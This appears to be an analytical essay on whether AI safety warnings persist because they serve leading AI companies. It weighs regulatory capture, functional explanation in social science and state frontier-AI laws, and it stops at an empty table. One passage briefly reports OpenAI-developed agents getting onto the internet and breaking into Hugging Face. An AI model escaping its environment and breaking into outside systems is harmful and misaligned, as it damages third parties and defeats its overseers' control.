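# Does AI Safety Discourse Persist Because It Serves Leading AI Companies? How to Test the Claim

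## The claim, who makes it and four ways to read it

AI safety discourse is the body of public warnings, research agendas and policy proposals about severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including human extinction. Academics, campaigners, officials and the people who build AI systems all contribute to it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking every AI lab to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Over 30,000 people signed it (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024, *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*). In September 2026 industry leaders Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX also asked the leading companies to slow down (Brock, 2026, *Anthropic investor Lonsdale says AI firms stoking fear to sway policy*).

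A few companies, usually named as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, lead the market for the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. In competition policy, these companies are called incumbents, meaning firms that already hold the position a newcomer would have to win.

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's influence shifts its regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. A rule can also favour large firms without any of them having influenced it, and this is easy to confuse with capture. For example, a big restaurant chain complies with food-safety rules more easily than a family café does, because it has lobbyists and can spread the cost over many kitchens. Kahn (2026) draws this comparison in defence of regulation in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, and adds that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and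 still has more than 3,000 of them.

Critics of the AI companies argue that warnings about dangerous AI, and the calls for regulation that go with them, persist because they protect the companies already ahead.

### The accusers

JD Vance, the US vice-president, made a mild form of the accusation at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. He said that restricting AI now would "unfairly benefit incumbents", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He added that the people who demand regulation most aggressively very often already have an incumbent's advantage, and that when such a company asks for safety rules, politicians should ask whether the rules serve the public or the company. Vance advised suspicion but did not name a company or allege a plan, and he closed by acknowledging that not all concerns about safety "go out the window".

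In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI "czar", accused Anthropic by name, writing on X that it was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also held the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting startups. Sacks was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, who had described himself as "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and pointed out how much Anthropic and the administration agreed on (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Amodei also rebutted the charge, and the investor Reid Hoffman took Anthropic's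 side (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026 on *All-In*, a podcast he co-hosts. As Kahn explains the charge, Anthropic uses fear of AI to win rules so strict that only Anthropic can easily comply, and the rules then eliminate rival startups and open-source models (models that anyone can download and run). Amodei answered that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage" frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He noted that many of the rules it has backed exempt firms below a certain revenue or training budget, or less capable models.

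The investor Gavin Baker, a guest on the same podcast, blamed Amodei's warnings for turning the public against AI and increasing opposition to data centres, which makes business harder for AI companies. This is in tension with Sacks's complaint, but both could be true, because a warning could damage the industry as a whole and still leave Anthropic better placed within it. Anyone who makes both complaints has to say which effect is larger.

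In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, an engineer at Anthropic, resigned in a post on X that called for a pause in development. Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down, Altman backed it, and OpenAI disclosed that it had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) described how the companies' worries about antitrust law made many people suspect ulterior motives. In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks said that the fear was "becoming a panic". *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reported that he also suggested Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated".

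Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the technology company Palantir, joined in on 25 September at a Reuters event in Austin. He criticised people close to Anthropic and at OpenAI for funding outside groups that advocate stronger regulation. He thought this could let a few companies write the industry's rules and entrench themselves. "We don't want an oligopoly that controls all of our policy", he said. Lonsdale owns a small stake in Anthropic, which he said he was proud of, so if he is right, he stands to gain from the conduct he criticised. He also granted, in Brock's account, that "safety is a real thing".

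These speakers want less regulation, or at least distrust calls for more, but people on the left make the accusation too. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Donald Trump a fool for thinking that AI needs no regulation, then warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. The fullest academic version appeared in November 2026. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, argue that alarm about AI has become a moral panic, meaning public outrage far in excess of the objective harm, and that this panic is peculiar because the people who sell the technology stoke it. They want stronger antitrust, consumer and labour law, which is close to the opposite of what Sacks wants. A reader therefore cannot infer someone's views on regulation from their acceptance of the accusation.

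### Three alleged benefits

"It serves the companies" covers at least three different allegations, and they depend on different facts.

Vance, Sacks and Lonsdale mostly have barriers to entry in mind. In this account, warnings alarm the public and legislators, legislators pass rules, and small firms give up or never start because the costs of complying do not shrink with the size of the firm. Suppose a law required every developer to spend $10 million a year on testing. Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026 by the estimate Kahn cites, could easily afford this. A startup with revenue of $5 million would close. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. The effect depends on how legislators draft the law, and exempting the startup would remove the barrier. Luccioni and LaCroix list licensing, thresholds based on computing power and costly compliance procedures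 as measures that may favour established laboratories, "depending on how such measures are designed".

Hype can help AI companies even if no law is passed. Saying that a product could end civilisation implies that it is immensely powerful, and investors will pay for a powerful product. Bristow and colleagues add that talk of existential risk makes the work sound important and prestigious, which helps with recruitment. Critics could also point to the timing in 2026. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, noted that the companies were presenting themselves as cautious market leaders just when they needed fresh capital before listing their shares.

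The third allegation is that safety discourse distracts from present harms. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk was again pushing aside dangers that already exist. Her example was the military use of AI: "these systems are already used to kill people". Luccioni and LaCroix list more harms, including strain on energy grids, water depletion, labour exploitation, the appropriation of data and surveillance. Their example of distraction is from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI had developed got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. They argue that talk of "rogue" agents presented a company's security failure as an unpredictable quirk of the technology, and so drew attention away from ordinary questions of corporate responsibility and product safety.

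Hype, distraction and regulatory barriers partly conflict as explanations, though critics often treat them as supporting one another. Hype raises the value of every company that sells AI, including challengers, and a challenger with new capital is better able to overcome a regulatory barrier. Distraction helps any firm with something to hide, whatever its size. Only the barrier specifically helps incumbents against their rivals. It also requires legislators to act, while distraction works best when they don't. Bristow and colleagues report how critics reconcile the two: companies appear to call for regulation, of a hypothetical superintelligence, while avoiding regulation of the humbler products they already sell. This account is coherent, but it is more specific than "fear is good for business" and harder to establish.

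### Four readings

Suppose now that at least one of the benefits is real. It is still unclear what the critics have claimed about the discourse itself. Four claims are in play:

1. AI safety discourse makes incumbents better off. This is the benefit claim.
2. Incumbents knowingly promote safety concerns in order to obtain rules, money or attention that favour them. This is deliberate capture, taken a little broadly so that it covers all three alleged benefits.
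3. AI safety discourse persists because it makes incumbents better off: the benefit feeds back and helps to keep the discourse going, whatever anyone intends. This is the functional explanation, an explanation of a practice by its effects.
4. AI safety discourse persists mainly because people find the arguments and evidence for the danger convincing, and any benefit to incumbents is a by-product. This is the sincere-belief account.

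The benefit claim does not address motives or explain why anyone warns about AI, just as umbrella sellers' gains from rain do not explain why it rains. The claim could be true whether executives are honest or lying, so it cannot settle the dispute alone, though people on both sides often argue as if it could.

Deliberate capture is a claim about motives, so whoever makes it needs evidence of what executives wanted and expected, from internal documents or from a comparison of their lobbying with their speeches. It does not entail the benefit claim, because executives can plan to profit from fear and miscalculate. If Baker is right about the public mood, such a plan at Anthropic would have been a bad one. Deliberate capture also leaves most of the discourse unexplained. A plan inside one company might account for what that company publishes, but the 30,000 people who signed the 2023 letter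 did not work there. To explain why the discourse persists, the critic must also claim that the companies' promotion sustains it.

The functional explanation entails the benefit claim and adds that the benefit helps sustain the discourse. It leaves open what the people involved believe or intend. Suppose a company's managers give grants to researchers who make its products sound formidable, simply because the managers enjoy reading their work, with no thought of regulation. The funded groups hire and the others shrink. After ten years, the surviving literature suits the company very well, although each author believes every word of it. An executive could also notice the benefit and pay for more, but the explanation doesn't require anyone to intend the result. This makes it the most interesting of the four readings and also the easiest to assert lazily, because a critic can fall back on it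 whenever evidence of a plot fails to turn up.

On the sincere-belief account, which the essayist Scott Alexander has defended against the accusation, people warn about AI risk mainly because they believe the warnings. This can be true even if the warnings are wrong, since people can sincerely hold a mistaken belief for a long time, and even if companies also profit. Proof that Anthropic gained from a safety law would therefore not refute the account, just as proof that Amodei means what he says would not refute the functional explanation.

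These two readings disagree about what would happen to the discourse if safety rules, funding rounds and news cycles all stopped favouring incumbents, while the arguments and evidence about AI stayed the same. If the discourse would carry on much as before, then belief sustains it, whereas if it would wither, the benefit to incumbents does. Real cases may well lie between the two, and then the disagreement is over how much each contributes.

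"Strategy" and "orchestrated" are words about intention, and Sacks is alleging deliberate capture. Vance makes the benefit claim and adds a question about motive. Lonsdale's position falls between the two, since he says that the companies are pushing something dangerous and that it could entrench them. Amodei's reply about exemptions addresses only the part of the benefit claim that concerns barriers. A law that exempts every startup in California could still advertise the power of Anthropic's models. None of these speakers explains how the benefit keeps the discourse going. Their audiences may well conclude that safety talk lasts because it serves the leading companies, but that goes beyond what the speakers said.

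### Sorting the phrases in one paper

Luccioni and LaCroix come closer to it. Their paper is good for practising the sorting because its wording shifts between the readings, sometimes within a page.

Take first their statement that alarmism "functions as sophisticated marketing hype". The verb suggests a functional explanation. The reason they give, however, is that a technology able to destroy civilisation must be powerful and therefore valuable, and this tells us only how the alarm produces a benefit. Nothing in the sentence runs from the benefit back to the alarm. It is the benefit claim, in its hype version. (A heart functions as a pump, and it also functions as a source of thumping noises. Only the pumping helps to explain why animals have hearts, and the word "functions" does not tell us which kind of effect we are looking at.)

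Elsewhere they write that alarmism is "actively cultivated and weaponised by the industry elites". "Weaponised" implies intent, so this is a claim of deliberate capture, and it calls for evidence about what those elites intend. At this point, though, they mostly describe who is speaking. They contend that the main proponents of the catastrophic-risk view are the chief executives, chief scientists and major investors of the frontier laboratories. Even if that is accurate, it doesn't establish why these people warn of catastrophe.

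A third phrase points the other way. The moral panic, they argue, "inadvertently reifies" (treats as a real thing) the idea of AI as a single autonomous agent. The people who do this are largely the industry's opponents. When protesters and well-meaning critics rage against "AI" in general, they confirm the companies' own picture of their product, which adds to the companies' power. "Inadvertently" rules out a plan, at least on the protesters' part. An unintended effect that benefits incumbents is part of a functional explanation, but the explanation also requires the companies' added power to produce more protest or keep the existing protest going. It might do so, because larger companies build more data centres, which attract protests, but that is probably not the mechanism they have in mind.

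"Strategically advantageous" is ambiguous. Luccioni and LaCroix apply it to the industry's odd practice of frightening people about its own products, which they say is advantageous because confusion and fear divert attention from real-world harms. Read strictly, this is the distraction version of the benefit claim, since a practice can be advantageous to a company that never sought the advantage. But many readers will take "strategically" to mean that the companies intended it.

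The paper comes closest to describing a feedback loop when it says that the prospect of catastrophe justifies faster investment in safer systems, while the promise of great benefits secures the authority and resources to build them. One could extend this into a full loop, in which richer laboratories hire more people to warn publicly about catastrophe and the warnings bring in more investment. That would be a testable feedback mechanism. The paper does not take this last step, and it calls alarm and hype "legitimation strategies", which reintroduces the idea of intent.

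None of the four phrases expresses the sincere-belief account, although the paper's introduction contains material for it. The introduction mentions warnings from some of the field's most revered researchers and open letters with thousands of signatures, and these researchers and signatories are hard to classify as "industry elites".

### What the claim has to specify

The word "persists" limits the claim to why AI safety discourse continues. Why it began and why it grows are separate questions, and an answer to one of the three may not help answer the others.

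The functional explanation does little to explain how AI safety discourse began. Bristow and colleagues trace the community that worries about uncontrollable AI to mid-twentieth-century problems in control theory. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, so benefits to these companies cannot have started the discourse. The claim that AI companies invented safety fears is therefore historically false, but the discourse could still persist because it serves them, even though it began for other reasons.

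Growth is also different from persistence. Coxon's resignation triggered the burst of alarm in September 2026. That explains why the discourse grew that month, but not why it already existed or why it had lasted through a period when the vice-president was lecturing summits against excessive caution. A discourse persists when it continues under conditions in which it might have faded, so a critic who claims to explain its persistence should be able to describe what fading would have looked like.

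The critic must also say which discourse they mean. Bristow and colleagues warn against treating everyone concerned with AI risk as one camp, and different proposals would affect an incumbent differently. The pause Coxon wants would stop the leading companies from selling anything better than they have now. Independent testing before release, which Amodei and Altman favour, would cost those companies money and perhaps cost others more. According to the Associated Press report in ABC News, the companies' aims may not match Coxon's, even though they used his post to advertise their own safety work. If the companies benefit from testing rules, that doesn't explain why people call for a pause.

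People who make the claim have different companies in mind. Sacks means Anthropic, Lonsdale means Anthropic and OpenAI, and Luccioni and LaCroix add Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. None of them singles out Meta, though it is an incumbent on any ordinary definition, and one would expect safety discourse to serve Meta too if it served incumbents as such. The period also matters because companies' positions change. By the figures in Kahn's newsletter, Anthropic's revenue in August 2026 was running at more than seven times its pace at the end of 2025. Anthropic was much smaller when Sacks first accused it than when he did so ten months later, and any advantage that depends on size would have been smaller too.

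With all these blanks filled in, the claim might be that between February 2025 and November 2026, proposals for mandatory testing of frontier models remained in American politics because they made Anthropic and OpenAI better off than their competitors. This is more specific than "fear-mongering", so we can say what would count against it, such as a testing law that left the two companies worse off.

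## What a functional explanation has to show

Even this more specific claim explains proposals for testing by one of their effects, and a cause has to come before its effect. Money that Anthropic makes in November cannot explain why a legislator introduced a bill in February. Jon Elster, a Norwegian political theorist and a leading critic of functional explanation in social science, addresses this problem in *Explanation by Consequences and Natural Selection* (2007). The consequences of a single action cannot explain that action, but when people do the same kind of thing repeatedly, the consequences on one occasion can help to cause the next. For example, when parents pick up a crying infant, the infant cries more often afterwards, probably without ever noticing that crying gets it picked up. Elster calls this reinforcement. He says the other way consequences can explain a recurring pattern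 is selection.

A critic can say that testing proposals persist because they benefit Anthropic and OpenAI, provided that the benefit from earlier proposals helped bring about later ones. Philosophers and sociologists have argued for half a century about how much evidence it takes to show this.

### Natural selection and competing firms

Many Arctic animals have white fur, which makes them hard to see against snow. *How to Make a Functionalist Argument* (Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa, 2025) uses this case to show how a trait's effect can explain its presence. The paler ancestors of these animals escaped detection more often and left more offspring, which inherited the pale fur. "They are white because it hides them" is shorthand for this history, in which the concealment of earlier animals explains the fur of later ones. The explanation would fail if all the ancestors had been equally pale,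 or if the offspring had not inherited their parents' colour.

From a history of this kind we can also learn which of a thing's effects explain why it exists, such as the heart's pumping rather than its thumping. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa call an effect with such a history a proper function. A role function is whatever a thing does in some present setting. Someone who tightens a loose screw with a knife gives the knife the role function of a screwdriver, but loose screws don't explain why there are knives. Similarly, an AI company that quotes a professor's warning in a pitch to investors gives the warning a role function, but further evidence would be needed to show that such uses help explain why professors issue warnings.

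Some economists explain the habits of firms by a process like natural selection. *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes* (Pettit, 2000) describes their argument that firms whose decision-making procedures bring in more profit survive and prosper, so these procedures become common. Suppose ten of fifty haulage firms check their fuel bills every week because their founders were suspicious by nature. These ten catch more errors, and twenty years later most of the surviving firms check weekly. The managers may say they have always done it this way, but their firms are still in business partly because of the savings.

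Elster wrote of this kind of case that "there can be no objection to it" (*Marxism, functionalism, and game theory*, 1982). It still counts as functional, even though people make all the decisions, because the managers need not have chosen the procedure in order to make the firm profitable, as the instructor explains in comments on a set of seminar papers from the University of Wisconsin (*Sociology 915 Interrogations #9*, 2004).

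AI companies are firms, so the market case may well apply to what they say and do. It applies less easily to everyone else who warns about AI. A university department doesn't go bankrupt when its research stops suiting Google, so a critic who wants to explain the whole discourse has to show some other way that the benefit to AI companies keeps people outside them warning about AI.

### Elster's conditions and the missing mechanism

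Elster published his conditions for a valid functional explanation in 1983, and Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa quote them in full. Suppose someone explains a practice X by its effect F on a group Z. In plainer words than Elster's, the explanation is valid if and only if:

1. X really has the effect F.
2. F benefits Z.
3. The people who produce X do not intend F.
4. The members of Z do not recognise F, or at least do not recognise that X causes it.
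5. F maintains X through a causal feedback loop that passes through Z.

In the AI case, X is safety discourse, Z is the incumbents, and F might be a barrier that keeps their rivals out. Conditions 1 and 2 together are the benefit claim. Condition 5 makes the explanation functional. Elster's main complaint, the missing-mechanism objection, is that social scientists assume the feedback loop when they should demonstrate it.

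Elster's objection applies even when the benefit is real. One student in the Wisconsin seminar cited a breakfast-cereal advertisement that reported a study in which children who ate breakfast did better at school. Social class turned out to explain the difference. The instructor replied that this was a fair objection to the study but a different one from Elster's. Elster would grant that breakfast improves marks, then ask how better marks cause children to eat breakfast. Without such a link, the marks don't explain the breakfasts. Likewise, an economist who proves that a safety law raised Anthropic's market share has shown a benefit, but to explain the law by that benefit, the economist must also show how the benefit helped cause it.

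Pettit, a philosopher with some sympathy for functional explanation, finds the same gap in several classics of sociology. Émile Durkheim explained religious rituals by the social solidarity they promote. Kingsley Davis and Wilbert Moore explained the unequal distribution of rights and privileges by saying it helps fill positions that society needs but individuals find unattractive. Even if these benefits are real, the reader still doesn't know how they keep the practices going. Pettit calls this the problem of the empty black box.

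Conditions 3 and 4 are more doubtful. Taken literally, condition 4 would nearly defeat the critics' case at the start. Sacks has described the alleged benefit on a podcast and Amodei has answered him, so the companies have heard of it. A company that sincerely denies the benefit might still count as not recognising it, but it is hard to believe that nobody at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta has noticed any advantage in safety talk.

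This would dismiss the critics too easily. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa call the restriction to hidden benefits "an enormous mistake", for two reasons. At least some of the people involved in a recurring practice can usually see what it does. And claims about benefits that nobody intends or recognises are very hard to refute, which they think helped persuade a generation of sociologists that functional explanations were akin to conspiracy theories.

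Jackson (2002), in *Functional explanation in economics*, describes a middle case that Elster's conditions leave out, between intending an effect from the outset and never noticing it. People may discover an effect they didn't intend, then keep the practice because they like the result. For example, a company might publish a frightening report for honest reasons, see its valuation rise, and pay for another report partly because of that rise. The benefit then feeds back into the practice, and it seems unreasonable to deny that it helps explain the second report just because the company noticed it.

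It is therefore better to drop conditions 3 and 4 and keep the other three. The functional explanation then overlaps with deliberate capture, so we need another way to tell them apart. Elster, as the Wisconsin instructor explains him, distinguishes between anticipated and actual effects. Executives who promote a warning because they expect it to produce a favourable law act on an anticipated effect, and their expectation explains their conduct even if the law never passes. A functional explanation requires an actual effect that has already happened and has helped to keep the practice going. The company with the two reports fits both descriptions, because the actual effect of the first report led it to expect something from the second.

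### Evidence before the mechanism

The philosopher G. A. Cohen, who defended Marx's theory of history in 1978 as a set of functional explanations, thought Elster was asking for too much too soon. His example, quoted in the Wisconsin notes, is that we can correctly say giraffes developed long necks because long necks helped them feed, even if we don't yet know how the usefulness of the neck led to its appearance.

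Cohen's evidence for the "why" comes from parallel cases. AcaWiki's *Functional Explanation* gives his general law as "If (if A, then B), then A", meaning that wherever a practice would have a certain effect, the practice comes about. Suppose a researcher studied ten industries where public alarm about the product would protect the market leaders and ten where it would hurt everyone. If alarm lasted for decades in nine of the first group and only one of the second, it would be unreasonable to insist that the benefit had nothing to do with it just because nobody had yet traced how the benefit kept the alarm going.

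Elster replied that a third factor might cause both the practice and its apparent benefit. For AI, the obvious third factor is danger. Warnings about dangerous products last because people keep finding the products dangerous. Such products may also be expensive to make safe, and that expense tends to make safety rules favour large firms. Nine of the ten industries in the first group might simply be the ones with dangerous products. The researcher would then find the whole pattern even though the benefits had never helped any warning persist.

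Cohen is right that there can be evidence for a functional explanation before anyone knows the mechanism, as has happened in much of science, but the cases compared must involve technologies that informed people consider similarly dangerous. He also conceded that Marxists had not yet elaborated their own functional claims well, and critics of the AI companies have hardly done better.

Harold Kincaid, another philosopher, treats the worry about third factors as an ordinary research problem. In *Assessing Functional Explanations in the Social Sciences*, Kincaid (1990) admits, "I think much functionalism is bad science", but he blames the way it is practised, not the principle. According to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, he analyses a functional explanation as two claims, that A has the effect B and that A persists because it has that effect. Both are causal claims, and we can test them as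 we test others, by looking for correlations between practices and their surroundings and then controlling for anything else that might produce them. Medical researchers do the same when they establish that a drug helps before anyone understands how.

One could test this on AI safety discourse by taking proposals that experts consider about equally well supported, ranking them by how much each would help incumbents, and checking which are still under discussion five years later. If the proposals that help incumbents more lasted longer, that would support the second of Kincaid's claims, although hidden differences between the proposals could still be responsible. If they lasted no longer, the critic would need to explain why.

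Kincaid also describes an indirect test based on optimality. The researcher shows that a practice would best solve some problem, that selection would favour the best solution, and that this is the practice we observe. The argument is weak here because incumbents who wanted protection from rivals could rely on patents, exclusive contracts for computer chips or quiet lobbying, without telling the public that their products might kill people. Jackson makes the general point that if another institution could do the same job equally well, the job does not explain why we have this one. The researcher would also have to explain why so much of the discourse, including calls for a pause, looks badly designed for the purpose. Kincaid recognises that real processes may be too complicated for such a simple scheme and asks for better models and statistics.

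### Feedback without natural selection

The demand for a mechanism may help defenders of functional explanation. Schwartz (1993), in *Functional Explanation and Metaphysical Individualism*, argues that Elster's explanation by mechanisms vindicates functional explanation better than Cohen's general laws do. Defenders then have to identify the mechanisms, and the American sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe had offered several in a 1968 book.

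Stinchcombe defined a functional explanation as one in which the consequences of a behaviour or social arrangement are "essential elements of the causes of that behavior". This definition doesn't mention natural selection. He thought that many social, psychological and biological processes could make the effect help cause the behaviour or arrangement, and that none of them was philosophically special. Reward is a simple example that doesn't depend on people dying or companies failing. A person's behaviour pleases others, who give the person status, favours or access to resources in return, and the person does it again.

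He also modelled social change as a Markov chain, a series of trials in which each step depends only on the current state. A town might have a parking rule that annoys shopkeepers. They complain, and the council keeps redrafting the rule until the fifth version happens to suit them. The complaints then stop, and the rule stays for thirty years. The town had only one rule at a time, so rival rules never competed, but the benefit to shopkeepers still explains why the fifth version lasted and the first four did not.

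Stinchcombe's other favourite model was the thermostat. When someone opens a window in a heated room, the temperature falls, the furnace comes on and the room warms up again. If a practice works like this, something will restore the benefit whenever outside pressure reduces it, possibly in a different way. He drew a practical test from the idea. If people give erratic and unconvincing reasons for a practice, and it continues where those reasons don't apply, its real cause is probably some consequence they haven't recognised.

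Critics could use that test on AI. Suppose advocates of a testing law defended it by citing the risk of bioweapons, then cyberattacks, then loss of control, and their campaign continued unchanged as each reason was refuted. Critics would then have grounds to suspect that something else was sustaining the campaign. But they would first have to check that the reasons had been refuted, because advocates with several good reasons may mention a different one each time, and may add another when they learn of a new hazard.

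Stinchcombe successfully rebuts the view that functional explanations in social science depend on natural selection, and Elster's market case is too narrow a test for them. But Stinchcombe's definition is broad enough to include explanations that Elster would classify differently. If voters re-elect a president because they expect his policies to benefit them, Stinchcombe can call this a functional explanation of the re-election, whereas Elster would call it intentional, since the voters act on expected effects. A critic who relies on Stinchcombe must therefore specify the kind of feedback and give evidence that it has operated on AI safety discourse. Several processes in the AI industry could connect the discourse's benefit to companies with its persistence. Naming one is a start, but it doesn't explain how the process works.

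### Resilience and the golf club

Pettit's reply to Elster changes what a functional explanation is meant to explain. One can ask why a practice emerged, what has sustained it until now, or how well it would survive if conditions turned against it. Pettit calls this last property resilience, and he argues that a benefit can explain a practice's resilience even if it has so far played no part in creating or sustaining the practice.

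His example is the golf club. Suppose a sociologist notices that golf clubs bring their members useful business contacts and says this is why the clubs are such an established part of professional life. The members say, truthfully, that they joined because they like golf or because their friends had joined. The sociologist's explanation of what has filled the clubs so far is therefore false. Now suppose the fees double and people start to leave. Those who leave lose touch with clients, find business harder, and begin to return. Others see this and decide to pay the higher fees. The contacts, which had played no part in anyone's decision for thirty years, stop the decline in membership.

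Pettit calls this virtual selection. "Standby selection" may be a clearer name, since the benefit helps sustain the practice only when its usual causes fail.

Pettit came to the idea through a parallel problem in economics. Economists assume that people mostly pursue their own advantage, but in ordinary life people appeal to friendship, fair play and past promises, and seem to mean it. The problem is how self-interest can explain what people do when they aren't thinking about it. He answers that it stays in the background until being decent would require too great a sacrifice. In his view, the economist's explanation and the functionalist's face the same difficulty and will "sink or swim together". This makes it awkward to dismiss functional explanations as mystical while explaining friendship by self-interest.

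Standby selection fits the AI case well in one respect, because it is compatible with complete sincerity. Every safety researcher might believe every warning, just as the golfers love golf, and the discourse might still owe its resilience to the companies that would rescue it if belief began to fail. But a critic who makes this argument can claim only that the benefit would keep the discourse going then, not that it has done so up to now, which is a much weaker claim than most accusers seem to mean.

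The reply is weak because it can be made about almost any practice that benefits somebody powerful, since someone might step in to revive it. We would need to know who would notice the decline, how they would connect it with their own losses, and whether they could do anything about it. The golf example works because a member who leaves feels the loss personally and can reverse it by paying to rejoin. The best evidence would be a past slump from which the practice clearly recovered because of its benefit. Failing that, one could look at similar practices elsewhere. If golf clubs that were excellent for business closed as readily as those that were useless for it, the sociologist would be wrong about resilience too.

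### Losing now to gain later

Suppose that a safety law costs the leading AI companies a great deal of money. A critic who thinks that safety discourse persists because it serves these companies can still say that the law serves them in the long run, because it will keep rivals out in the 2030s.

Elster (1979), in *Ulysses and the Sirens*, criticized this move in Marxist writing about the state. When a government did what capitalists wanted, Marxists said it served capitalist interests. When it did something capitalists hated, such as limiting working hours, they said it served capitalists' long-term interests by keeping the system stable. Elster described this as "Heads I win, tails you lose". If a theorist may choose the time-scale after seeing the result, no result can count against the theory.

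A critic can also change the beneficiary to fit the case. According to the Wisconsin notes, Elster complained that Marxists could explain any state action by the interest of the individual capitalist, of the capitalist class, or of Capital as such, which might need to distance itself from the class to look legitimate. A critic of AI companies could likewise say that a law that favours Anthropic serves Anthropic, that a law that hurts Anthropic but helps its larger rivals serves the incumbents as a group, and that a law that hurts them all makes the industry look respectable. Each explanation could be true in some cases, but a critic who is ready to use any of the three is no longer making a testable claim.

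Elster's second objection was that functional explanations cannot appeal to indirect strategies, which involve accepting a loss now for a larger gain later. He argued that only intentional actors can do this. If a practice persists because of its effects on a group, then bad effects in the near future should weaken or end it before the good effects arrive.

Suppose a testing law costs a company $50 million a year for three years and then brings in $100 million a year because two rivals have left the market. If the company's support for such laws depends on what they have earned it so far, that support should shrink in the first and second years and perhaps disappear before the rivals leave. An executive who forecast the later gains could accept the early losses, but then the forecast explains the company's support, and the critic has switched from a functional explanation to deliberate capture.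 Elster charged that Marxists made this switch without evidence that anyone had the intentions it required, and so ended up with a conspiratorial view of history.

His "only" is slightly too strong. Oaks don't plan, yet an oak spends decades growing wood before it bears many acorns. Natural selection can favour an early cost that brings a later gain if enough earlier oaks have lived through both, because it then acts on the two together. A rich company might also survive three bad years through inertia. But selection cannot favour a practice for a gain that nobody has yet received. OpenAI and Anthropic are young companies, and laws aimed at their most capable models are even more recent. Selection therefore cannot explain a practice in 2026 by an advantage expected in the 2030s, which can only have influenced people who expected it.

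### Four questions for the AI case

Much of this dispute is about how to draw conclusions from incomplete evidence, and its participants agree on more than their tone suggests. A critic who argues that AI safety discourse persists because it benefits incumbents should be able to answer four questions.

1. Is the benefit real? The critic should name the company or group, the benefit and the period before looking at the results, and should subtract the costs. "Better off" also needs a comparison, for example with the same company in a world without the law. What executives hoped for belongs with deliberate capture.

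2. Is there variation? As Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa point out, there can be no selection without difference. Some warnings, research agendas or proposals must have suited incumbents better than others, whether they competed at the same time or followed one another like the drafts of the parking rule. Ylikoski (2001), in *Understanding Interests and Causal Explanation*, who found that explanations by interests were often vague about what they explained, recommends asking why one thing happened instead of a stated alternative. Here we might ask why testing proposals survived when proposals to break up the largest laboratories did not, if that is what happened.

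3. Does the benefit cause retention? The variants that suited incumbents must have lasted longer or grown more, and the benefit must be part of the reason. Either the critic traces the feedback from the benefit to the people who keep the discourse going, or they compare cases and control for other causes, above all for how convincing the evidence of danger was. A critic who claims only standby selection has to show what would set the rescue in motion and why it would work.

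4. What would count against the claim? It would lose support if warnings that cost incumbents money lasted just as well as warnings that earned it, given equally good arguments, or if a discourse carried on unchanged after the benefit had disappeared. The standby version would fail if interest slumped, the companies stood to lose by it, and nothing brought the discourse back. A critic who answers such findings by pointing to the 2030s has to produce evidence that somebody at the companies was planning for the 2030s.

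## Checking whether safety discourse benefits the leading companies

Whether a company is better off depends on the alternative. Suppose a state passes a mild safety law instead of a strict one. The leading AI companies are better off than under the strict law but slightly worse off than under no law, so the mild law can accurately be called either a benefit or a burden. To test whether safety discourse benefits these companies, we should compare their position with what it would be if there were much less of that discourse. Legislators probably wouldn't have proposed the strict law in that case either, so avoiding it doesn't count as a benefit of the discourse.

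A company can also lose money and still gain an advantage if its rivals lose more. The allegation about barriers to entry depends on this possibility.

### The cost of complying

Suppose complying with a safety law costs every developer $2 million a year. That is 10% of revenue for a firm with revenue of $20 million, and 0.02% for a firm with $10 billion. The small firm may have to raise its prices or close, and the large one may then win its customers. If those customers bring in more than $2 million a year in profit, the law leaves the large firm better off by raising its rival's costs. If the law exempts firms with revenue under $500 million, only the large firm pays.

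The R Street Institute, a free-market American think tank, expects AI safety rules to work as they do in the version without the exemption, but it doesn't measure the effect of any AI law. It would rather leave governance to insurers and voluntary standards bodies. It also describes a market in which five or six companies have taken turns in the lead, ten more are close behind, and prices adjusted for quality have fallen by about 80% since 2023. R Street thinks this competition gives incumbents a reason to want protection, which may be true but doesn't show that a law protects them.

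Three American states have passed safety laws for frontier models, and all three set the same thresholds. A frontier developer is anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting the revenue of any company that controls it. The California duties described below come from *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in AGORA's online archive of AI laws. The New York duties come from the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois duties come from *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

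| Law | Large frontier developers | Other frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
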